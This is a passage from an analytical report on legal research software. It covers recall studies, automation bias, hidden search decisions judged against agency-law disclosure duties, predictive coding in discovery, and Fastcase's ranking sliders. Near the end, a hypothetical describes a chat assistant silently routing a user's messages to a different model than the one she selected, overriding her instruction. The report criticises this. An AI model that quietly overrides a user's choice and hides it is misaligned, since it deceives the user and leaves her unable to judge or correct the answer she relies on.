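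The 20 percent figure cannot easily be applied to legal research. The collection consisted of letters, memos and minutes full of slang and misspellings, while judges write more uniformly. One Chicago litigator told Bauman that he could find his firm's old motions quickly because lawyers use standard phrases such as "open and obvious". But Blair writes that a study by Daniel Dabney found similarly poor results in case-law databases, and that Westlaw's internal tests did too. He gives no figures for either, and his source for the Westlaw tests is a personal communication.

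The experiment also involved only two lawyers and one collection. The lawsuit had recently ended when testing began, so nothing depended on whether the lawyers found everything, and they may have stopped sooner than they would have before a trial. Bauman adds that poor document management in the BART case would have hampered any search method, and that 20 percent is not an inherent limit of text searching.

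Newer software that adds synonyms or compares meanings might connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation". But STAIRS also had a thesaurus, which an engineer spent 18 months building, and it led to no relevant documents that plain searching had missed. It linked engineering terms, while the lawyers needed links between the different ways people talked about the legal issues.

### Salton's criticism

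Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist and pioneer of automatic text retrieval, thought Blair and Maron had drawn the wrong conclusions. Salton (1986) argued in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* that the performance of STAIRS was typical of working systems and even rather good. He compared it with Medlars, a medical database of more than 700,000 documents that human experts had indexed by subject. An evaluation of Medlars in the 1960s had used about 300 queries.

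| Type of Medlars search | Recall | Precision | Documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Medium | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

The STAIRS results look almost the same as those of the narrow Medlars searches. One interpretation is that the lawyers had also run narrow searches and could have raised their recall with broader ones, though they would have had to read more irrelevant documents.

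Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it. In a NASA experiment with 44,000 documents and 40 queries, searching the words of titles and abstracts had a recall of 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for searching by manually assigned subject terms. Manual indexing had better precision, at 74 percent compared with 63 percent.

Blair and Maron (1990) answered these arguments at length in *Full-text information retrieval*. Blair gives two of the main responses in separate articles. First, he argues that the recall figures for Medlars were unreliable. Swanson had argued that the methods used to estimate them were biased, and Blair points out that a halfhearted search for missed documents always makes recall look high. Second, he argues that broader searching was impractical in a collection where one word could bring up 10,000 documents. Blair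 conceded that he and Maron had not compared their system with manual indexing, but he doubted that an indexed system would have had recall much below 20 percent.

Salton was right that the experiment could not show one kind of system to be better than another. But he accepted that the searches had found only about a fifth of the relevant documents, and his criticism does not change the fact that the lawyers believed they had found more. If 20 percent was an ordinary result, as he argued, lawyers may commonly overestimate how much their searches find.

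### Trust in the order of the results

The STAIRS lawyers read everything the paralegals sent them. A lawyer looking at a ranked list can also miss a case that the software retrieved, because it is fortieth on the list and she stopped reading after the tenth result. In the web traffic figures that Mart cites, the first result drew a third of the visits.

Those figures could mean that people trust the order, or that the best results are at the top and people recognize them. Ordinary traffic data cannot separate the two explanations, because position and quality change together. A researcher can separate them by secretly reversing the list. Users who still open whatever comes first are relying on position, while those who skip down to the result that used to be first are judging for themselves.

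How much a searcher should trust the order of search results depends on the formula that ranks them. STAIRS could rank documents by five formulas based on word counts, but none of the rankings had a statistically significant correlation with the lawyers' own ratings. A searcher who read only the top of such a list would have gained nothing from the ranking. Commercial legal databases do better. In Mart's comparison, the first five results were more often relevant than the next five on all six services.

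The success of search tools may make a lawyer less cautious. She finds useful cases at the top nearly every time, so she learns to stop there and never discovers what was in fortieth place. Software that learns from her behavior also lacks information about the cases she missed because, as Sheppard points out, users react to results before they know how the research will turn out, and they know only the cases they have read.

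### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

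Checking whether a cited case exists takes one click, while checking whether an answer has left out a case takes a new search, perhaps several. If effort discourages lawyers from checking as it did the people in the experiment, they will catch fewer omissions than false citations. Lawyers may do even worse than the participants, who had the wrong suggestion in front of them, because an omitted case doesn't appear in the answer at all.

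Expertise does not remove the bias entirely. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts corrected deliberately wrong scores on identical pieces of student work. Some experts were told that the score came from a person and others that it came from AI. When the score was too harsh, the corrected marks of those told it came from AI were 22 percent further from the objective rating than the marks of those told it came from a person. When the score was too lenient, the stated source made no detectable difference. One of the researchers complained in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works and do not test it.

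Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fit their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. According to the survey, this is because many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

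Judges do have such an incentive. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge rejected an AI system's recommendations about cash bail in 30 percent of cases, according to Harvard (2024). The judge was far from accepting them automatically, although the trial covered only one judge and a rejection may be wrong. A judge deciding bail is also in a better position than a lawyer doing a search, because she can read the defendant's file and form her own opinion before she looks at the recommendation, while the lawyer usually has no independent list of the cases that exist.

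The evidence on people in law using AI research tools is thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who reported encountering fabricated citations also reported checking AI output more often. Encountering fabrications may have made them more careful, but it is equally possible that careful students find more fabrications because they check more. The survey also relied on self-reports and did not test whether students caught errors.

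If bad experiences do teach people to check, they teach them to look for invented cases more than for missing ones. A student who looks up an invented case and finds nothing will remember it. But if an AI answer leaves out the controlling case, she may hand in her memo and never hear about the omission, so she will probably keep checking citations while trusting the answer to be complete.

### Practice without feedback

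Lawyers who rarely write their own queries may lose the ability to think of alternative wordings. A lawyer who no longer considers what else a court might call a truck driver will be slower to suspect that an AI answer missed the cases on "commercial motor vehicle operators".

That is plausible, but the STAIRS experiment suggests that there was less skill to lose than one might think. The participants were so proficient that IBM used them to demonstrate the software to potential customers. Yet Blair reports that their searches were no more successful in the second half of the test than in the first. A likely reason is that searchers who retrieve many irrelevant documents notice immediately and rewrite the query, but nothing shows them when they have missed 316 relevant ones, so they can't learn from the mistake.

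The missed documents could be found, but only with more work than most clients would pay for on a routine motion. The researchers had more than 40 years of combined experience in information systems and sometimes spent over 40 hours on a single request. In one case they searched for an engineering term, "trap correction", found four other names that people had used for the same system, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

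### Whether terms-and-connectors searching was a safety net

Sheppard raises the objection that lawyers have used natural-language searches for years without apparent trouble. He suggests that terms-and-connectors searching may have served as a safety net, because lawyers could follow one kind of search with the other to look for anything they had missed. In a 2013 survey he cites, about two-thirds of lawyers used terms and connectors more than "occasionally".

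The survey shows that most lawyers could still use terms-and-connectors queries to check a natural-language search, but not that they did so. A lawyer who always writes such queries and a lawyer who writes one to check a natural-language search would give the same answer about frequency. The absence of trouble is also weak evidence that searches are complete, because missed cases would rarely cause visible trouble. The person most likely to expose a gap in a lawyer's research is her opponent, who will cite a case that hurts her. He has much less reason to mention a case that would have helped her, apart from the narrow duty in Rule 3.3 to disclose controlling authority that he knows about.

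A second search adds less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first. Suppose 20 cases are relevant and a natural-language search finds 12. If a terms-and-connectors search finds half of the relevant cases, and is as likely to find the remaining eight as any others, it will add about four, for a total of 16. But in the dog-bite example, the literal search would have added nothing, because it found only case 1, which both of the other searches had also found. Blair and Maron's lawyers had only explicit queries, which missed four-fifths of what they needed.

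A second search is still useful because it helps show how much the first one missed. Suppose a lawyer's natural-language search found 15 relevant cases, and her terms-and-connectors search finds 10, of which only five were on the first list. If the second list is a fair sample of the relevant cases, the first search found about half of them, so there are about 30 in all, and she has now seen 20. The estimate of the first search's recall is probably too high, because both searches tend to find the cases that use the usual words and miss the ones that don't. Even so, the five new cases give her a reason to keep searching, which she would not have found by rereading the first list.

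Lawyers may be giving up this check. In the 2013 survey, more experienced lawyers used terms and connectors more often, and Sheppard inferred that younger lawyers were less inclined to use them. He expected competition among vendors to speed up the move to natural language. The survey can't show whether the habit is declining, because young lawyers might adopt it as they gain experience. It also predates answer tools, some of which have made the check harder to run. The 2024 version of Lexis+ AI did not support connectors, so a lawyer who wanted a literal search had to start again elsewhere after she already had a finished answer.

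## When it is acceptable to leave a search decision to software

Every way of searching leaves some decisions to software or other people. A lawyer who writes her own terms-and-connectors query still relies on the software to order the results and on editors to choose what the collection includes. She cannot check all of these decisions, so the practical question is which ones software may make without her knowledge.

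### The case for hidden decisions

A search tool that asked for approval at every step would be unusable. If Westlaw runs more than sixty queries for one search, as Yao reports, and a lawyer spent ten seconds checking each, she would wait more than ten minutes to see her first case. Long before the end, she would probably start clicking "accept" without reading. People also live with hidden software decisions every day. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, a court ruling on software that sorts documents for a lawsuit, Peck (2012) points out that everyone with email relies on a spam filter, "even if they do not realize it".

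Lawyers relied on research decisions they couldn't see long before software made them. A lawyer using a printed digest never saw the cases its editors had considered and left out. When a partner asks a junior colleague for the law on sealed loads, the colleague's memo seldom lists the searches that failed or the cases rejected after reading one paragraph. If lawyers accept such choices from people, it is hard to see why a program should have to disclose all of them.

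Sheppard warns that fully disclosing how a legal search algorithm works could do harm, because sophisticated users could try to make cases disappear from the results, much as businesses try to push their sites to the top of Google. He also doubts that most lawyers would understand the algorithm if they saw it. A data scientist at Bloomberg Law told him that a machine-learning model may consist of millions of numerical weights and may be impossible to interpret in human terms.

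A missed case may also matter less if the search is only one step in the research. *Case law retrieval* (Locke and Zuccon, 2022), a survey of methods for finding court decisions, describes a disagreement over how many cases a lawyer needs to find. Dabney held that she needs every relevant case, while Gerson suggested that she mainly needs one good case quickly, because she can follow its citations to the rest. In the trucking example, a lawyer who finds one trial-court decision might reach the supreme court's ruling through the citator, even if her search missed it. Locke and Zuccon take a middle position, that lawyers need high recall but only as much as the client can afford.

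### Turtle's comparison of the two kinds of search

Hidden decisions may also produce better results. The main evidence, which Locke and Zuccon summarize, is a 1994 experiment by Howard Turtle, then a researcher at Westlaw. He ran 44 searches as both Boolean and natural-language queries on two collections of legal documents and measured the results assuming that a lawyer reads only about the first 20.

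| Collection | Measure | Boolean | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 documents | Precision | 42.3% | 57.0% |
| 12,000 documents | Recall | 24.4% | 32.9% |
| 410,000 documents | Precision | 61.1% | 75.9% |
| 410,000 documents | Recall | 21.7% | 26.9% |

In the larger collection, a lawyer reading 20 results would have found about 15 relevant documents with natural language and 12 with Boolean queries. According to *The extended Boolean model versus ranked retrieval*, part of a textbook on search, Westlaw's own reference librarians wrote the Boolean queries. They could spend as long as they liked on each one, while the natural-language queries were fixed in advance. Although the librarians had full control over their wording, their queries did worse than the natural-language ones on most of the searches.

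Precision and recall are less independent here than they look. Natural language raised both by about 35 percent in the smaller collection and by about 24 percent in the larger one, as one would expect if Turtle calculated them from the same 20 documents. The 20-document cut-off also limits recall. The averages imply roughly 56 relevant documents per search in the larger collection, so even if all of the first 20 were relevant, recall would be only about 36 percent.

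The cut-off may have favored natural language too. Westlaw traditionally listed Boolean results by date, newest first. If Turtle kept that order, a Boolean search could have retrieved an important older case but received no credit because it was fortieth on the list. A lawyer willing to read all forty would have found it. Some of natural language's advantage may therefore have come from better ranking, which doesn't require the software to change the user's words.

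Turtle got a different result in a later experiment with Donald Metzler, which tested several automatic methods on the kind of documents that parties exchange in lawsuits. Their methods did much better than the median automatic entry in the same evaluation, but had lower estimated precision and recall than a reference Boolean search when the lists were the same length. This does not refute Turtle's first experiment, because the documents were not court decisions, but it suggests that the better method depends on the documents and on how far down the list people read.

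However, Boolean searches of case law have performed poorly on their own. Dabney's tests of Westlaw and LexisNexis, which Blair cited without figures, found recall of 11 to 20 percent in 1986 and 26 to 32 percent in 1993, according to Locke and Zuccon. The tests used different collections and questions, so the increase may not mean that the products improved. Locke and Zuccon call Turtle's study the best of its kind and "in essence, the only" one. A Westlaw researcher conducted it on private collections more than thirty years ago, two years after Westlaw began to sell natural-language search. The study is good evidence that keeping control of a search can make it less effective, but it doesn't reliably show how large the difference is today.

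Users may now lose less control when they leave a search decision to software. Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, connected a language model to a Boolean search engine and let it write and revise queries on 86 general topics. For a question about the social issues in goth rock, one of its queries combined "goth" and "post-punk" with lists of alternatives such as "politics" and "society". A person could read that query and see what it would miss. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant documents first, the system scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for a search by meaning and 0.82 for the best method, which used language models to reorder results.

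Much of that score depends on documents that no one had graded for the original evaluation. Clarke and Smucker had a second language model grade them, and without its grades the score falls to 0.53. The model that wrote the queries also ordered the final list by its own judgments of relevance, and a user can't inspect those judgments the way she can inspect a query. Clarke and Smucker call their results exploratory, partly because the collection was public when the model was trained. But if the approach works for case law, a lawyer could let software choose the search terms and still see which ones it chose.

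### What a user cannot do about an unknown decision

If the software drops "sealed" from the trucking lawyer's query and she knows it, she can correct the decision by making the word mandatory. If the product doesn't allow that, she can compensate by reading the results with the missing word in mind or by trying another database. If that fails too, she can tell the partner that the search did not separate sealed loads from open ones, and the partner can decide whether to pay for more research. If she doesn't know the word was dropped, she will do none of these things, and her memo will describe the search inaccurately.

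The comparison with a junior colleague is therefore limited, because the partner can ask the colleague about her choices. A colleague who has heard about the client may also volunteer that she was unsure whether to include open loads.

A flaw in a search product also affects everyone who uses it, whereas a junior lawyer's blind spot affects only the memos she writes. If both sides in a lawsuit and the judge's clerk use the same product with the same hidden rule, all three may miss the same case, and the usual safeguard of an opponent looking for gaps will fail. Mart recommends searching in more than one database for this reason. But that takes time and a second subscription, and a lawyer who sees nothing wrong with her results has little reason to do it.

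Hidden decisions also make it harder for lawyers to choose between products. Sheppard says vendors want customers to notice that their searches are better without being able to tell why. He thinks this encourages companies to compete on speed and simplicity, which users can judge, and that a product could leave out vital cases in the process.

Most arguments for hidden decisions justify letting software decide, but not hiding what it decided. Turtle's natural-language queries would have found the same documents if Westlaw had displayed how it interpreted them. Only the arguments about manipulation and attention are reasons not to tell the user. The risk of manipulation seems small for most decisions, because a user who is told that the search ignored "sealed" learns nothing about how the software weighs citations against dates. Mart argues that vendors could disclose much more about what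 their algorithms favor without giving up trade secrets. Users' limited attention is a better reason, since sixty notices would be as useless as none. Software therefore needs some way to select the decisions worth reporting.

### What an agent has to tell a principal

People who act for others must also select what to report, and agency law has a rule for this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act for another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* describes this as a duty to tell the principal all material facts affecting the principal's interests.

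A real estate agent doesn't have to tell the seller about every phone call, but she does have to report a higher offer. By the same standard, legal research software could include "investigated" in a search for "investigates" without notifying the user, but it would have to show that it had dropped "sealed" from a query, because almost any lawyer who typed that word would want to know.

The Restatement's rules on consent are also useful here. Section 8.06 covers acts by an agent that would otherwise be disloyal, such as buying the principal's property. The principal's consent protects the agent only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't want to know. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the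 relationship.

On that model, a lawyer gives meaningful consent by turning off notices about stemming, but not by having once accepted terms of service that mentioned "algorithms to improve your results." The closest parallel to disloyalty would be a vendor that ranked its own treatises above more useful sources without saying so.

The analogy has limits. Software is not a legal person and can't agree to act for anyone. The vendor is a legal person, but it sells the same service to thousands of lawyers and has not agreed to work under the control of any one of them. The duty to inform also assumes that the agent has some idea of what the principal cares about. A colleague who has discussed the case knows that "sealed" is the important word, but the software may give it no more weight than the other four.

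Enforcement is a further difficulty. Kolt (2026), in a law review article on AI agents, uses agency law to identify problems such as an agent having more information than its principal. But he warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A colleague who conceals a shortcut may lose her job, but that threat has no effect on a ranking formula. Agency law therefore offers a good standard for what a search tool should report, but much less help in making the tool report it.

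### A test of five questions

The arguments above lead to five questions to ask about any decision that software makes without telling the user. These questions are this report's own synthesis and have no legal force.

1. Would the user have chosen the same?
2. Would an error show in the output?
3. Can the user undo the decision in time, before she relies on the result?
4. What does it cost if the decision is wrong?
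5. Has anyone measured how well the software performs on this kind of task?

A simple formula shows how the answers fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong for this user, *d* the chance that she notices and fixes it in time, and *L* the loss if she doesn't. Then:

expected loss = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Knowing what users would choose and how the software performed in tests helps to estimate *p*. The value of *d* depends on how visible errors are and how much time is left to undo them.

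Suppose that automatic spelling correction is wrong 2 percent of the time, that a lawyer catches 95 percent of the mistakes, and that each one she misses wastes $200 of her time. The expected loss per correction is 0.02 × 0.05 × $200, or 20 cents. If she bills $300 an hour, spending five seconds reading a notice about the correction costs about 42 cents, which is more than the notice could save.

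Now suppose that when a tool reports finding no authority, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, the researcher catches 5 percent of those mistakes, and each missed mistake costs the client $50,000. The expected loss per report is 0.10 × 0.95 × $50,000, or $4,750. Real probabilities for commercial products are not available, but a notice that takes five seconds to read would be worth reading even if the expected loss were a thousand times smaller.

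The table applies the test to six decisions.

| Decision | Same choice? | Would an error show? | Can she undo it in time? | Cost if wrong | Performance measured? | Acceptable without notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a typing error | Nearly always, except for unusual names | Usually | Yes, by retyping the word | Usually a few minutes | Vendors could count how often users reverse it | Yes, for ordinary words |
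| Stemming | Usually | Extra cases show, but missing ones don't | Yes, if she knows the right symbol | Usually low | Vendors could test it word by word | Yes, if a help page lists the exceptions |
| Applying a default jurisdiction | Only if it suits the case | Sometimes, from the names of the courts | Yes, with a click | High, because binding law may be missing | The effect is predictable without a test | No |
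| Dropping a search term | Depends on the term | Rarely | Only if she finds out | Low to very high | Little public evidence for legal queries | Only if the word could not affect the meaning |
| Hiding unpublished opinions | Often, but not always | No | Yes, if she knows about the filter | Usually moderate | Vendors could count the hidden opinions | No |
| Ending with "no authority found" | Only after a thorough search | No | Only by searching again | High | Partly, and tests of AI tools found many omissions | No |

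Whether software should hide unpublished opinions depends on the task. These opinions usually don't bind later courts, so a lawyer writing a brief may be glad to have them left out. If she is advising a client on whether to settle, she may want every ruling the judge has made on similar facts, published or not. The software can't determine which task she is doing, but a notice that it had hidden 43 unpublished opinions would let her decide whether to see them.

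Software can acceptably choose a default jurisdiction if it shows the lawyer which one it chose. A single word next to the search button, such as "California", is enough. If she then leaves the setting alone, she is knowingly delegating the decision.

Dropped terms are the hardest to classify because the software would have to identify which words matter. Dropping "the" is harmless in "duties of the truck driver" but not in a search about "the insured". A tool that can't distinguish these cases should report every dropped word, or at least every one that appears in a quoted clause.

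The last row shows a weakness in the test. It covers one decision at a time, but a report of "no authority found" depends on all the decisions before it. Suppose a controlling case has a 95 percent chance of getting through each of five hidden steps, such as stemming, filtering and the top-k cut-off. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Each step might pass the test by itself, yet the search would miss the case almost a quarter of the time. When a search returns nothing, the lawyer has no cases in which she might notice a problem, so the tool should list every decision that could have excluded a case.

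Lawyers will also struggle to answer the question about measured performance. *LLM vs. Lawyers* (2024), a study of methods for finding a particular kind of British judgment, reports, as Locke and Zuccon do, that researchers lack standard collections for comparing case-law searches. Locke and Zuccon list four public collections that come close, but the only one with millions of documents has just 12 queries.

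### Two examples outside law

In 2009 an Amazon technician changed a hidden label to mark some books as "adult". According to Mart, the change excluded 57,000 books from search results, including books with tags such as "gay", "health" and "reproductive". Few shoppers looking for a book on health would have chosen to hide those titles. They could not tell from the remaining results that anything was missing, and only Amazon could undo the change.

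Mart writes that users, particularly authors, noticed the problem. An author knows that her book exists and has a reason to look for it, while a shopper who has never heard of the book can't tell that it is missing. Legal databases have fewer people in the author's position, since a judge is unlikely to search for her own opinions to see whether they still appear. The Amazon example also shows that a hidden decision can harm someone other than the user. The author loses a sale when a shopper buys a different book, though the shopper loses little. In legal research, the harm from a lawyer's missed case often falls on the client.

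Chat assistants can raise a similar problem. Suppose a user selects one AI model and the assistant passes some of her messages to another without clear notice, perhaps because it costs less to run or has stricter safety rules. She would probably not mind if she had asked for a pancake recipe, but she might well mind if she had asked for an analysis of a contract. A weaker answer could look as polished as a stronger one. She could repeat the question with the model she wanted, but only if she learned of the switch before she used the answer.

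The company could measure the effect of switching models by giving both the same questions, but the user sees only one answer. The difference can be large, as Vals AI's legal research test showed. Switching also overrides the user's instruction, which makes it harder to defend than a choice the user left open. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, a human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. Even when there is a good reason to switch, the assistant could name the model next to each answer, which would take almost none of the user's attention.

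### Predictive coding in litigation

Courts have had to decide when lawyers may trust software's decisions in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gives the other its relevant documents. In predictive coding, lawyers label a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from these labels and scores the remaining documents, and the lawyers review those with high scores. They seldom know why a particular email received its score.

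*Da Silva Moore* appears to be the first court ruling to approve predictive coding. Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. Both sides accepted the method in principle but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 documents with the highest scores, at an estimated $5 each.

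MSL proposed cutting off the ranked list at 40,000 documents, a top-k cut-off like those in search by meaning. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck rejected the proposal as a "pig in a poke" because MSL had chosen the number before anyone knew how many relevant documents ranked below it. He wanted to see the statistics before deciding where to set the cut-off.

Peck approved a plan with several checks. MSL would train the software in seven rounds, reviewing at least 500 documents in each, and Peck left open the possibility of more rounds. MSL's lawyers would then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to check for highly relevant ones. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it used for training and checking, except privileged ones. eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a district judge upheld Peck's orders in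 April 2012 over the plaintiffs' objections.

In an article before the case, Peck had written that he would be less interested in the science inside the vendor's "black box" than in whether it found relevant documents with high recall and precision. He also wanted proof of a valid process, including quality control. In terms of the five questions, he allowed the software to make decisions that nobody could follow because the parties would measure the results and could correct them before the trial.

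Other courts soon took a similar view. In 2014 the US Tax Court allowed predictive coding and compared the choice between people and software to the choice between a paralegal and a senior attorney, which courts normally leave to the party producing the documents. The other side could ask the court to order more if it could support its belief that the response was incomplete. In a 2015 lawsuit between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, Peck wrote in *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review a.k.a. Technology Assisted Review (TAR)* that it was "black letter law" (settled law) that courts would permit a party to use the method.

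Judges still disagreed about whether a party had to reveal the documents it used to train the software. Peck favored openness but noted that the other side could check the work in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end or sampling the discarded documents. He also insisted that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), if one expert reviewed an entire collection and a second judged the results, recall and precision would typically be only about 65 percent each, because experts disagree about relevance.

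### Checking by sampling

Suppose that software finds 1,800 relevant documents and discards 100,000. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find three that are relevant. If the same share of all the discarded documents is relevant, the number missed is:

100,000 × 3/1,500 = 200

Recall is therefore about 1,800/(1,800 + 200), or 90 percent.

That estimate rests on only three relevant documents, and another random sample might easily have contained one or six. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of relevant documents among the discarded ones is about 0.04 to 0.58 percent. A sample of 1,500 would contain three or fewer relevant documents only 2.5 percent of the time if the true share were at the top of that range, and three or more equally rarely if it were at the bottom.

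The software may have missed between about 41 and 583 documents, which puts its recall between 76 and 98 percent. A sample four times as large, with 12 relevant documents, would give the same estimate of 90 percent but narrow the range to between 84 and 95 percent. A lawyer who reports only the 90 percent makes the check sound more precise than it is.

When a collection is large, the software may have missed many relevant documents even if a sample of its discards contains none. If MSL's software had discarded 2.9 million documents and the lawyers had found nothing relevant in their sample of 2,399, the software could still have missed about 3,600 at the 95 percent confidence level. The sample must also come from everything the process removed. If a keyword search keeps only 70 percent of the relevant documents and the software then finds 90 percent of those, the true recall is 63 percent,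 but lawyers who sampled only the software's discards would estimate it at about 90 percent.

### Why lawyers cannot easily check a case-law database this way

Westlaw and LexisNexis do not normally offer customers a random sample of the cases a search left out. A lawyer can open the results and run other queries, but those queries also favor some cases over others. In discovery, the party running the software has the whole collection and can draw any sample from it.

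Random sampling would seldom help a legal researcher find cases her search missed, because relevant cases are so rare. Locke and Zuccon report that Westlaw held about 11 million documents in 2012. If a search of a collection that size missed five relevant cases, a random sample of 1,500 documents would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of including any of them. A sample with no relevant cases would show only that the search had probably missed fewer than about 22,000. Limiting the search to a state with 100,000 cases would raise the chance of finding one of the five to about 7 percent.

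The cost would also be out of proportion. At the $5 per document that MSL estimated, reading 1,500 documents would cost $7,500, and court opinions are usually longer than emails. A company facing a large lawsuit can spend that once to check a review of three million documents, but a lawyer may research several questions in a day.

It takes less work to sample the documents that narrowly fail a terms-and-connectors query, as Blair and Maron did. The lawyer can do this because she knows what the query required. With a natural-language search, she doesn't know which rule excluded a case, so she can't relax that rule to see what else it excluded.

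Recall is also a less useful measure for a lawyer researching case law than for the parties in discovery. A party that hands over 90 percent of its relevant emails has probably done well by the standards of human review. A lawyer who finds 90 percent of the relevant cases may still lack the controlling one, so she would need to know how often a search misses controlling cases.

Vendors are in a much better position to find out how often each type of search misses controlling cases. They can search their whole collections, and Locke and Zuccon write that commercial providers have in-house teams of lawyers who judge relevance. A vendor could run several hundred questions with known controlling cases through its own product and publish the miss rates without revealing how the ranking works.

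## How a tool can show its decisions and let the user change them

Published miss rates would help a lawyer choose a product, but not see what the software did with a particular query. She can see that only if the product shows her its decisions, and she can correct them only if it lets her. A product can offer a short notice, an option to search literally, adjustable ranking, a research plan that needs her approval, or a full log of the search.

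### Notices and literal searches

A notice takes the user the least time. The trucking lawyer can read "These results may not include 'sealed'" in a second or two, and if a link next to it makes the word mandatory, she can undo the decision at once. But she learns nothing about the cases themselves, so she wouldn't know if making "sealed" mandatory excluded a supreme court decision that said "closed trailer" instead.

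A notice also covers only the choices the designers know they made. Mart describes an experiment in which three groups of programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same driving data. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed written specification. The programs issued the driver anywhere from zero to 661 tickets. All three groups assumed perfect driving conditions, although nobody had told them to. If they had listed their assumptions for drivers, they might well have left that one out.

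A literal-search option lets the user stop the software from changing her words. She can compare the literal results with those of an ordinary search to see which cases the changes added or removed. But she then has to think of the synonyms herself, which proved difficult even for Blair and Maron's skilled paralegals, and she has to learn each product's rules. On vLex Fastcase, which many American lawyers get through their bar associations, "AND" and "OR" work only in capital letters, and a search for two words near each other needs square brackets, according to Social Law Library's *Navigating the New vLex Fastcase* (2026).

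Like Lexis, Summon, a search product for library collections, applies stemming to Boolean queries. According to a help document that Mart quotes, Summon runs these queries through the same relevance software as any other query. Only administrators with a password could open the document, and Mart received the text by email from a colleague. Even if a search were completely literal, the software would still determine the order of the results.

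### Fastcase's adjustable ranking

Fastcase gave users some control over that order. It added the controls in response to discussions about how open vendors should be, according to Mart's 2018 *ABA Journal* article. Jenkins Law Library's *Database Search Algorithms* describes them as part of the Advanced Search page. By 2020 they were in the account settings.

Fastcase's *Customizing Your Caselaw Search Results* (2020) lists eight sliders. Four concern the document: how close together the search terms are ("responsiveness"), how often other cases cite it ("importance"), the level of its source ("authority") and its date. The other four favor documents that Fastcase users often read, save as favorites, print or email. The first four ran from 1 to 10, with defaults of 9 for responsiveness, 6 for importance, 4 for authority and 1 for date, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Fastcase Features* (2022).

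The guide does not explain how the software combines the sliders, so the table uses a weighted sum to illustrate their possible effect. It applies the default settings to the three invented cases from the earlier ranking example and ignores past use. The last column shows the totals after the user moves the date slider from 1 to 4.

| | Responsiveness (9) | Importance (6) | Authority (4) | Date (1) | Total | Total with date at 4 |
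|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (state supreme court, 1985) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| Baker (appeals court, 2009) | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Clark (trial court, 2024) | 8.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

Adams ranks first by a wide margin at the default settings, but moving one slider three notches puts Clark first by a tenth of a point. That suits a lawyer who wants recent rulings. But if the tool keeps that setting between searches, a lawyer who changed it for last month's project and forgot would see a trial court's ruling above the state supreme court's.

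The sliders show how much each factor counts relative to the others, while most vendors only name the factors. A researcher can also turn down the four usage sliders, repeat a search and see which cases rise, an experiment that outsiders could not run on WestlawNext.

But Fastcase states that the sliders change only the order of the documents, not which ones appear. If a search for "truck driver" misses the supreme court's opinion on "commercial motor vehicle operators", no setting will bring it in. The sliders may not cover every ranking factor, either. Harvard Library Innovation Lab reports that Fastcase ranks results by sixteen factors, but the guide lists only eight sliders. Fastcase's release note *7.4.0* advertises "over a quadrillion" possible configurations. Eight sliders with ten settings each would allow only 100 million, while sixteen would allow ten quadrillion, so Fastcase may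 at some point have offered more sliders than the guide lists.

Few users would know what to do with that many choices. In the Colorado Lawyer article, law librarian Baylee Suskin called the disclosure "refreshing" but advised readers to keep the default settings unless they had a specific reason to change them. She preferred filters for date, jurisdiction and type of material. The effect of a filter is easier to predict, but a filter removes cases that a slider would only move down the list.

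### Whether the sliders survive

Fastcase merged with vLex in 2023, and Clio, which makes software for running law firms, completed its $1 billion purchase of vLex in November 2025, according to Bell's *Clio In 2025* (2026). By October 2024, 11 bar associations had moved to the new vLex Fastcase platform. Diggins (2024), a vLex representative writing for Vermont lawyers, said the old platform would remain available for some time and that its end date was undecided. The State Bar of Michigan told members in *Fastcase to transition to new platform* (2024) that the service would eventually move entirely to the new interface.

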